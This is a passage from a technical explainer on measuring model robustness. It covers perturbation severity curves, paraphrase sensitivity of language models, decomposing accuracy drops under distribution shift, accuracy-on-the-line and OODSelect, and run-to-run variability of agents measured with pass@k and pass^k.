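| Second | 30% | 54% | 67.5% | 60% |

The first network loses 30 points under noise, compared with 24 for the second, but it still makes fewer errors on noisy images. A user who expects such images would therefore prefer the first.

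A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, applies a perturbation to each image in a sequence of frames and measures the flip probability, which *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) defines as the chance that the predicted label differs between consecutive frames.

mCE has a drawback for validation because it averages corruptions and severities that may never occur in a particular use with others that occur all the time.

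### Reading a severity curve

A severity curve shows the score at each level of a perturbation. Suppose the blur in the earlier test was level 2 of five, and the testers compare the classifier with another that is also 94% accurate on the original images:

| Blur level | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 93% | 94% |
| 2 | 91% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 93% |
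| 4 | 84% | 92% |
| 5 | 79% | 62% |
| Mean of levels 1 to 5 | 87% | 87% |

The first classifier gets steadily worse, while the second hardly changes until level 5 and then fails badly. If the hospital's images are never blurred beyond level 4, the second is the better choice, although the means are equal. A plain mean gives heavy blur the same weight as slight blur. If testers know how often each level occurs, they can weight the scores by frequency. With 70% sharp images, 20% at level 1 and 10% at level 2, the first classifier's expected accuracy is 93.5%.

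For text, no physical setting corresponds to the amount of blur. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, asked a language model to write changed versions of 100 school mathematics problems at five levels, then measured how much each had really changed. For most kinds of change, the measure was

severity = 1 − 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T the total length of both texts. A version that the model wrote for level 3 but that measured as level 2 counted as level 2. Automatic checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 versions, for example because a number or the meaning had changed. The measure makes the levels reproducible, but it is a poor guide to difficulty, since a harmless rewording can alter most of the characters.

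Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which accuracy is below 80% of its original accuracy. Four models from 2024 and 2025 had these collapse points:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Rewording | None | None | None | None |
| Typing errors and other noise | None | None | None | Level 2 |
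| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Longer background text | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |

GPT-4o mini was much more accurate than Phi-4 mini on the original problems, but adding irrelevant sentences made it collapse at the lowest level. The table also makes weak models look more robust than they are, because Phi-4 mini counts as collapsed only below 58% accuracy, whereas o4-mini does so below 78%. For the X-ray classifier, the limit would be 75.2%, which allows four times as many errors as on the original images. With about 128 tests per level on average, an accuracy near 80% has a 95% interval of roughly ±7 points, so some collapse points could be off by a level or more.

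Golsefid's overall curve, which combines all kinds of change, shows o4-mini falling from 98% to 65% at level 5. A severity curve is meaningful only if its levels differ in strength alone, but much of this fall comes from a change in the type of problem. The curve includes unanswerable problems, which the model should refuse, and for these the five "levels" are five different types of problem. Level 5 contains impossible premises, which o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini recognised only 7% to 8% of the time, whereas they recognised missing information, at level 1, at least 92% of the time.

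### Why combined perturbations need their own test

ISO/IEC require testers to evaluate perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. The separate results do not determine the combined one. Suppose blur costs the X-ray classifier 3 points and underexposure costs 2. If both affect the same images, the combination may cost only 3 points. If they affect different images, it may cost 5. It could also cost 15, if many images remain readable after either change but not after both. Testers can measure this interaction directly:

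interaction = combined drop − drop from the first − drop from the second

Evaluators cannot test every combination of perturbations. With 15 kinds of perturbation at five levels each, there are 2,625 ways to combine two different kinds. The sensible combinations to test are those that occur together, such as movement and poor exposure at the bedside.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers gave medical image models four equivalent prompts and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The results provide some evidence that weaker models are more sensitive to the wording when the input also contains long patient histories. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 remained stable, with kappas of 0.964 and 0.947. The comparison with shorter inputs is only approximate, because the researchers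 caution that kappas from the two settings are not directly comparable.

Ming and colleagues created versions that replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of the medical terms. For their main test, they replaced all the terms and also randomly deleted, inserted and swapped words. This test is demanding, but a drop in performance could come from either the replaced terms or the random edits. Random deletion can also remove a word such as "randomized", so the label would still be true of the article but perhaps no longer clear from the text. Testing each type of change separately would show how much of the drop it causes.

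### Rephrased prompts

For language models, rewording is the most common perturbation, because users phrase the same question in many ways. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, using the original wording of each question and five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. To get a distribution of scores, the study used 1,000 versions of each benchmark, each with one of the six wordings picked at random for every question.

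On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score on the original wording was above the middle half of this distribution for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one. The models' ranking hardly changed. The researchers conclude that paraphrasing lowers scores significantly, but these counts show the direction of the change, not its size. The distributions are narrow because random choices over thousands of questions largely cancel out. For example, with 14,000 questions and a within-question variance of 0.03, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so a drop of 0.2 points would put the original score outside the middle half.

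The results for individual questions are more informative. On average, models changed their answers to 15% to 30% of the questions across the six wordings.

Faghih and colleagues found a similar contrast in 13 models that wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The models ran without random sampling, so the variation came from the wording. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions, and SimpleQA of factual questions. In the table, "mismatch" is the share of questions for which the result on the original wording differs from the most common result across wordings, and "any disagreement" is the share with at least two different results:

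| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Average over wordings | Accuracy of most common result | Mismatch | Any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B, GSM8K | 94.2% | 88.9% | 92.4% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
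| Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 21.8% | 47.2% |

In the fourth row, accuracy is the same before and after the change to the input, although almost a quarter of the results differ. On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, a model could also decline to answer, so a result could change without switching between right and wrong. In the last row, changes to or from a correct answer can account for at most 1.7 points of the 21.8% mismatch, so at least 20 points must be changes between a wrong answer and no answer.

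Average accuracy over the wordings of GSM8K problems was lower by a suspiciously uniform 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, including the strong ones. If about 5% of the paraphrases had accidentally changed the problem, strong models would show much the same drop. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks of the paraphrases left their conclusions unchanged, but people could determine whether the problems had changed by reading the paraphrases on which most models failed.

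Faghih and colleagues also compare the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording with the share it answers correctly in at least one. They treat the second share as an estimate of latent knowledge. Both shares depend heavily on the number of wordings. For example, a model with an independent 50% chance of answering each of six wordings correctly would get all six right only 1.6% of the time and at least one right 98.4% of the time.

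Stronger models tend to be more stable. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a fixed answer format. Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions, found no significant difference between these conditions for any model. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the researchers could also show that all pairs of conditions were equivalent to within two points. They could not show this for any pair with the small models, because the results were too variable. A non-significant difference alone is therefore not evidence of stability.

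High scores also limit how much results can change. If a model is 98% accurate with each of two prompts, at most 4% of its answers can be right with one prompt and wrong with the other.

Even strong models can be sensitive to the prompt. With a standard prompt that included worked examples, GPT-5.4's accuracy on five legal classification tasks in *Confidently Wrong* was between 36% and 67%, while two Claude models scored above 87% on all five. GPT-5.4 reached 92.9% on one task with a simpler prompt that had no examples, so testing it with only the first prompt would have badly underestimated it.

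### Regenerated questions

Testers can also keep the structure of a question and change its details. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, uses templates made from 100 GSM8K problems to produce 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Its developers found lower accuracy on the variants across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. They used a GLMM, as NIST did for its benchmarks, and included a random effect for each template because an original and its 50 variants are related. The difference in log-odds between variants and originals was significant for only eight models, even without a correction for multiple tests.

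The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. When the statistical model included the numbers' total size, measured as the sum of their base-10 logarithms, the variant effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models tested. The regenerated questions therefore differed from the originals in difficulty as well as surface detail, and testers who regenerate questions should compare features such as number size before they run any model.

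The other 12 models may still score slightly differently on the variants, but a small difference would be hard to detect with only 100 original questions. At 80% accuracy, a score on that many questions has a standard error of four points. None of the 20 models is recent or has more than 27 billion parameters.

*MatheMagic* (2025) generates whole test sets from seeds. Most models scored consistently across five sets of 405 problems and across four prompts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose scores varied with the prompt.

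### The claim that robustness follows from performance

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes robust once it has mastered a task, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness.

Researchers tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six data sets, which ranged from judging film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They ran each example in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three random noise conditions (one with no noise) and two temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 answers were the same. Across models and data sets, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure of robustness.

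On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer all 24 times on 81% to 94% of the reviews. The researchers compared this with a baseline in which each answer is independently correct with the same probability p, so all 24 are correct with probability p²⁴. For IMDB, this baseline is only 33% to 54%. They conclude that the models are much more consistent than high accuracy would make them by chance.

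Ceiling effects explain part of the relationship between accuracy and consistency. An example with differing answers must include at least one wrong answer, so the share of such examples can be at most 24 times the error rate. Consistency must therefore be 100% at 100% accuracy and at least 28% at 97% accuracy, while below about 96% accuracy there is no minimum. The ceiling forces the trend only at the very highest accuracies, and the models' consistency on IMDB was far above the minimum.

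The more important problem is that the baseline treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose a model is always right on 90 of 100 reviews and has a 70% chance of being right on each of the other ten, whatever the wording. Its accuracy is 97%, and it gives 24 identical answers on about 90 reviews, well within the range for IMDB. The inconsistency here comes only from random sampling, but the results could look the same if the wording decided the answers on those ten reviews. Beating the baseline therefore shows that errors are concentrated on certain questions, but not why.

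A model can also be consistent because it always fails. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables that has its own robustness score. On FinQA, one of its data sets, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 63%. Lunardi and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (correlation −0.51), but more accurate among larger ones (correlation 0.79). Four of their weakest models had identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, probably because they always chose the same option.

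Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%. This 22-point gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues regard such differences as modest compared with the overall trend, but a developer who compared these two models only on accuracy would miss the gap.

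The evidence supports only the claim that small changes that preserve the meaning usually do little harm on tasks a model already performs almost perfectly. The researchers did not test closed models, attacks or changes of meaning. In Golsefid's test, o4-mini solved 98% of the original problems, but its performance collapsed under the strongest conflicting instructions. Testers could measure how much of the remaining inconsistency is due to wording by running one configuration 24 times and comparing the results with those from 24 different configurations at the same temperature.

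## Performance on data from a different source

Testing a model on X-ray images from another hospital is more realistic than testing it on blurred images, but if accuracy drops, testers cannot tell from the drop alone what caused it. The patients, the scanners and the people who label the images may all differ at once, and no image has a counterpart in the original test set. When testers blur images themselves, they know what they changed and can compare each blurred image with its original.

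*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* distinguishes natural shifts, where the new test set consists of unmodified images, from synthetic ones, where existing images are altered to test robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. Robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones, so a model that tolerates blur still needs to be tested on data from a different source.

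As with subgroups, a lower score can mean that the new cases are harder for any model. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) demonstrates this in a simulation with ideal predictors derived from the new data's own distribution. Their accuracy also changed with the size of the shift, which could not be due to poor robustness because they were already ideal for the new data. For the ImageNet tests, Taori and colleagues cited evidence against this explanation from a study in which people did about equally well on the original photographs and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of the test set.

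### Splitting a drop into its parts

Suppose the testers run the X-ray classifier on 1,000 images from a new hospital, where staff use portable scanners more often:

| Images | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Portable scanners | 70 of 100 (70.0%) | 180 of 300 (60.0%) |
| All others | 1,810 of 1,900 (95.3%) | 658 of 700 (94.0%) |
| All images | 1,880 of 2,000 (94.0%) | 838 of 1,000 (83.8%) |

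Accuracy is 10.2 points lower. Some of the drop comes from the mix of cases, because 30% of the new images are portable instead of 5%. The rest comes from lower accuracy on each kind of image. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the standard formula for separating the two. In terms of accuracy, it is

drop = Σ (pₖ − qₖ) × Aₖ + Σ qₖ × (Aₖ − Bₖ)

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of kind k at the original and the new hospital, and Aₖ and Bₖ are the accuracies on it. Here the two sums are

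(0.05 − 0.30) × 70.0 + (0.95 − 0.70) × 95.3 = 6.3 points

0.30 × (70.0 − 60.0) + 0.70 × (95.3 − 94.0) = 3.9 points

Even if the classifier had been as accurate as before on each kind of image, its overall accuracy would have fallen to 87.7%.

The parts of the drop are less certain than the total, which has a 95% interval of ±2.5 points. With the mix of scanners treated as fixed, the interval is ±3.5 for the 3.9 points and ±10.6 for the 10-point fall on portable images, which could therefore be due to chance.

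The split also depends on the order of the changes. The formula changes the mix first and the accuracies second. In the opposite order, the mix accounts for 8.5 points and the accuracies for 1.7. Portable images became both more common and harder for the classifier, and the order determines which part includes this joint effect. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them, which gives Shapley values.

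Changing the mix first fails if the new hospital has kinds of case that the original one never had, because Aₖ is unknown for those kinds, and changing the accuracies first fails if the original hospital has kinds that the new one lacks, because Bₖ is unknown. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) therefore compare accuracies only on a shared mix, where each kind's share is proportional to pₖqₖ / (pₖ + qₖ), so a kind missing from either source gets no weight. In the X-ray example, portable X-rays make up 9.6% of the shared mix. Moving from the original mix to the shared one lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, the change in accuracy within each kind lowers it by 2.1, and moving from the shared mix to the new hospital's lowers it by 6.9.

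| Method | Change in mix | Change within each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Accuracies first | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Average of both orders | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Shared mix | 8.1 | 2.1 |

In all four splits, the parts add up to 10.2 points and the mix accounts for most of the drop. A report should state which method the testers used, because the largest estimate of the part due to lower accuracy is more than twice the smallest.

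When data has many attributes, testers cannot list every kind of case. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict which source a case came from, and give the most weight to cases whose source it cannot identify.

### Using the parts to choose a remedy

Cai and colleagues tried their method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. One model, trained on data from West Virginia, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the model's inputs, although it affects employment and differs between the states. Their method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between the recorded attributes and employment. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

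Another model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed the drop in accuracy to kinds of people that were rare or absent in the training data, and new training data from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, more of the drop came from difficult cases already in the training data. Giving those cases more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data. The researchers created all three shifts themselves, so these results show that the method can recover a known cause, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

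Performance can drop within each kind of case because of the labels as well as the model. Gordaliza and colleagues studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using data on 53 patients from four centres and outlines by seven experts. Their performance metric was the Dice score, which measures how much two outlines overlap. When they trained a model on one expert's outlines and tested it against another's, they attributed 7.4 points of the drop to the change of expert and 1.6 to the images. When they tested on a centre that was not in the training data, they attributed 6.5 points to the images and 2.6 to the outlines. A hospital where the drop came mainly from the change of expert would gain more from agreeing on how to draw lesions than from adjusting its scanners.

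The figures are rough, with reported spreads of 5.8 to 9.1 points that are mostly larger than the figures themselves. A test meant to change only the expert still produced a figure of 1.6 points for images. This also gives an idea of how far off the method can be, although Gordaliza and colleagues suspect that the experts had labelled somewhat different cases.

A small average drop in performance can also come from a large drop among a few patients. Singh and colleagues describe a model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. If the whole loss fell on a tenth of the patients, the model's accuracy for them would be 20 points lower. The researchers' method, SHIFT, tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount in any subgroup above a minimum size. It tests separately for losses due to changes in the mix of cases and losses due to changes within each kind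 of case. If it finds such a loss, it tests which recorded variables could explain it. It keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so many variables will remain when the sample is small.

### Accuracy-on-the-line and effective robustness

Around 2020, several large studies suggested that developers might hardly need to worry about such details, because models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data.

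Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another from 90% to 76%. The 90% model is slightly better on the new data, but loses far more. They proposed comparing each model with what is normal for its level of accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on original data)

where β is a curve fitted to models without any special robustness training. For example, if ordinary models with 80% accuracy typically score 68% on the new data, a model that scores 75% has an effective robustness of 7 points.

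A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a robustness technique changes accuracy on the new data. Models trained to resist tiny malicious changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points because the training had made them less accurate overall.

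Most techniques had little effect on either measure under natural shifts. Models' accuracy on the original test set predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00). The main exceptions were some models trained on much larger and more varied data, but they gained only one or two points on ImageNetV2.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity in many more settings. They plotted in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy for thousands of models, with both axes on the probit scale. The probit Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. On this scale the models lay close to a straight line:

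Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would have 81.5% on new data, and one with 95% would have 87.5%. The fit had an R² of 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Models stayed on the same line when the network's design, the length of training or the amount of training data from the same source changed, though their position along it shifted.

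Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple mathematical model. Two classes have normally distributed features, with means at μ and −μ and a standard deviation of σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so the probit of its accuracy is a signal-to-noise ratio. On the new data, μ is multiplied by α and σ by γ, and the class means also move in a random direction. With many features, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ, so this movement barely affects accuracy. The probit of every classifier's accuracy is therefore multiplied by about α/γ, which is the slope of the line.

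Miller and colleagues inferred that improving in-distribution performance "reliably improves" performance elsewhere, but they left open whether this is the best way to improve it. Their explanation also requires the shift to be unrelated to what the model learned. That condition fails if a model relies on a cue that is helpful at one hospital and misleading at another.

They also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals used in training had between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital.

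### Evidence of an inverse relation

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten copies of a network that differed only in their training seed, and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds for one to ten epochs. Among the retrained versions of most copies, accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the familiar hospitals rose. The pattern was much clearer in another 24,000 versions that they trained to rely on different features from one another.

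Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse pattern. It vanished when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten copies together, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy but widely varying accuracy on data from the new hospital. They found inverse relations to some extent on four of five other data sets. Their examples do not show how common the problem is, but developers who keep only the models with top in-distribution scores will never discover it.

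### OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a data set with a positive relation overall can hide an inverse one, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that helps on the training source but misleads elsewhere, as when one kind of animal happens to appear mostly against one background.

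Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table of results with one row per model and one column per out-of-distribution image. It gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and looks for the weights that minimise

corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ × (S − Σ sⱼ)²

The correlation is calculated across models, with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the number of selected images close to a chosen size S. This search looks for images on which better models do worse, whereas slice discovery looks for images that one model gets wrong.

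The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each data set, from old and simple networks to recent ones. They used 60% of the models to select images and 20% to choose the settings, and measured the final correlation on the remaining 20%. For comparison, they also selected images in two other ways, at random and by taking those that the most models got wrong.

For chest X-rays, 1,800 models learned from four public collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality. The out-of-distribution data were 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across all of them, the correlation was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60. The paper's detailed results give slightly different values, 0.85 and −0.46:

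| Images selected | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 (all) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The reversal at 50,000 images is therefore better supported than the one at 55,000. It also appears in the rank correlation (−0.87), which a few extreme models cannot distort.

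The camera-trap result is weaker. 2,980 models learned to recognise animals in photographs from three locations, and the test images came from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 images and −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000. Random subsets of that size had a correlation of 0.89, and the 1,000 most misclassified images had a correlation of −0.24. But the rank correlation on the selected subset was only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18, so a few unusual models may account for much of the −0.77.

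Not every dataset has a large inverse subset. In PACS, models are trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, and the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below contained 250 of the 3,929 images.

### What a selected subset proves

A search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the result needs some defence. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the correlation stays negative for models that were not used in the selection. On the chest X-rays, it is weaker but still negative even when the models for selection and testing come from different families of network. The correlation remains positive on random subsets, and searches for subsets of different sizes pick many of the same images. Chance therefore cannot explain why models with better in-distribution scores tend to do worse on the selected chest X-rays.

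The size of the subset is easy to misread, however. Images that every model gets right have almost no effect on the correlation, so the search can include thousands of them to reach its target. An invented example with two models and 1,000 images illustrates this:

| Images | Number | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signs point to the wrong label | 100 | 50 | 10 |
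| Easy | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Difficult | 300 | 150 | 270 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80.0%) | 880 (88.0%) |
| Misleading and easy images only | 700 | 650 (92.9%) | 610 (87.1%) |

The stronger model performs worse on a subset that makes up 70% of the images, but all of its disadvantage comes from 100 images in that subset. Similarly, better models need not struggle on all 55,000 chest X-rays.

The example also has no spurious correlation. The 100 images could be of unusual patients or have wrong labels, and a model that reads the visible signs correctly will misclassify them. Salaudeen and colleagues use the most misclassified images as a control to rule out general difficulty and label errors, but this would not detect the problem here. The 700 images with the most errors would include all the difficult ones, on which the stronger model does better, so the control would show a positive relation,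 as it does for the chest X-rays at 55,000 images. Running the same search on test images from the training hospitals would be more informative. If it found an equally large inverse subset there, the change of hospital could not be the reason.

Some evidence does favour the researchers' explanation. Vision-language models not trained specifically for these tasks showed positive correlations on the selected images (0.94 for the chest X-rays). If the labels were simply wrong, better models of this type should have done worse too. But these models also make mistakes on images that are easy for the trained models, and those mistakes may largely determine the correlation. The researchers warn against treating this result as evidence of robustness, partly because the models may have been trained on the public images.

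It is also hard to say what the selected images have in common. The chest X-ray subset contains more cases of certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, but images with no abnormality are about as common as in the full set. The researchers had language and vision models describe the subsets, but one suggestion for a collection of everyday photographs was "x-ray or radiographic", which does not describe them.

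According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of images. The preprint has "is often" instead of "can be". The evidence supports the more cautious wording in the proceedings.

### Choosing between models

Across thousands of models, from poor to excellent, those with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also do better on new data. This strong correlation is of limited help to a developer choosing among three good models, because models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy can differ much more on new data than on familiar data, as the Camelyon17 models at 95% did.

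Teney and colleagues advise developers to track performance on several distributions instead of selecting a model by one score. For the X-ray classifier, the developers would keep a few candidates, including some slightly below the best at the original hospital, and run them all on the same labelled images from the new one, which allows a paired comparison. They should compare the candidates separately on portable and other images, then weight the results by the mix the hospital expects. A candidate that gains a point overall but loses ten on portable images would be a poor choice for a ward that relies on them.

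The developers chose the winner for its score on those images, so they need further images from the new hospital to estimate its accuracy there.

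## Consistency across repeated runs of one model

Once trained, the X-ray classifier always gives the same output for the same image. A language model may give different outputs for the same input, and an agent built on one can complete a task in one run and fail the same task in the next, with the same model. People who depend on every run succeeding need to know how often this happens, and they can't work it out from an average score.

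### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run is identical.

In practice, rounding errors can change the output. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers handle several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the chips add numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that if two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can reverse their ranking.

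In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical prompts at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this fix slowed the model by about 61.5% at first and by about 34% after further work by another team.

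Agents magnify small differences because each step depends on the ones before. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs at temperature zero in which a model had to change some software. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check", which led to different search commands. One run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, and the other succeeded.

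The researchers tested three models, each with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Each combination attempted the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench Verified ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the model's recommended temperature. Within each set of ten, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature zero did not reduce the spread. Temperature zero can also lower accuracy. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

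### Two agents that both average 60%

Suppose agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task in any run. Their average scores are the same, but their results over five runs of a randomly chosen task are not:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs | 60% | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99.0% |
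| Chance of five successes in five runs | 60% | 0.6⁵ = 7.8% |

A developer can find out which tasks agent A fails on and give those tasks to a person. If every run has to succeed, no task is safe to delegate to agent B.

The last two rows are known as pass@5 and pass^5. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over the tasks. To estimate them, testers run each task m times, where m is at least k, and count the successes c:

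pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. For a task with eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56 / 252, or 22%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power would give 33%. This shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

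Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a correct result, for instance by running tests on a program. Pass^k is the relevant figure when every attempt has to succeed, as when an agent issues refunds to customers. Both depend heavily on k, so a report has to state its value.

Real agents fall between A and B. The table compares two of Bjarnason and colleagues' results with what an agent would score if it had the same chance of success on every task:

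| Agent | Average (pass@1) | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Equal chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Equal chance on every task | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

The paper's introduction understates the instability. It gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic results, but that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.

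### Twelve metrics for agents

The broadest study of agent consistency is Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 GAIA tasks require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

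Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. A program made tool calls fail at random, for example with a timeout. Another changed the format of the data and tools, such as field names and the way dates were written. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the run records for broken rules.

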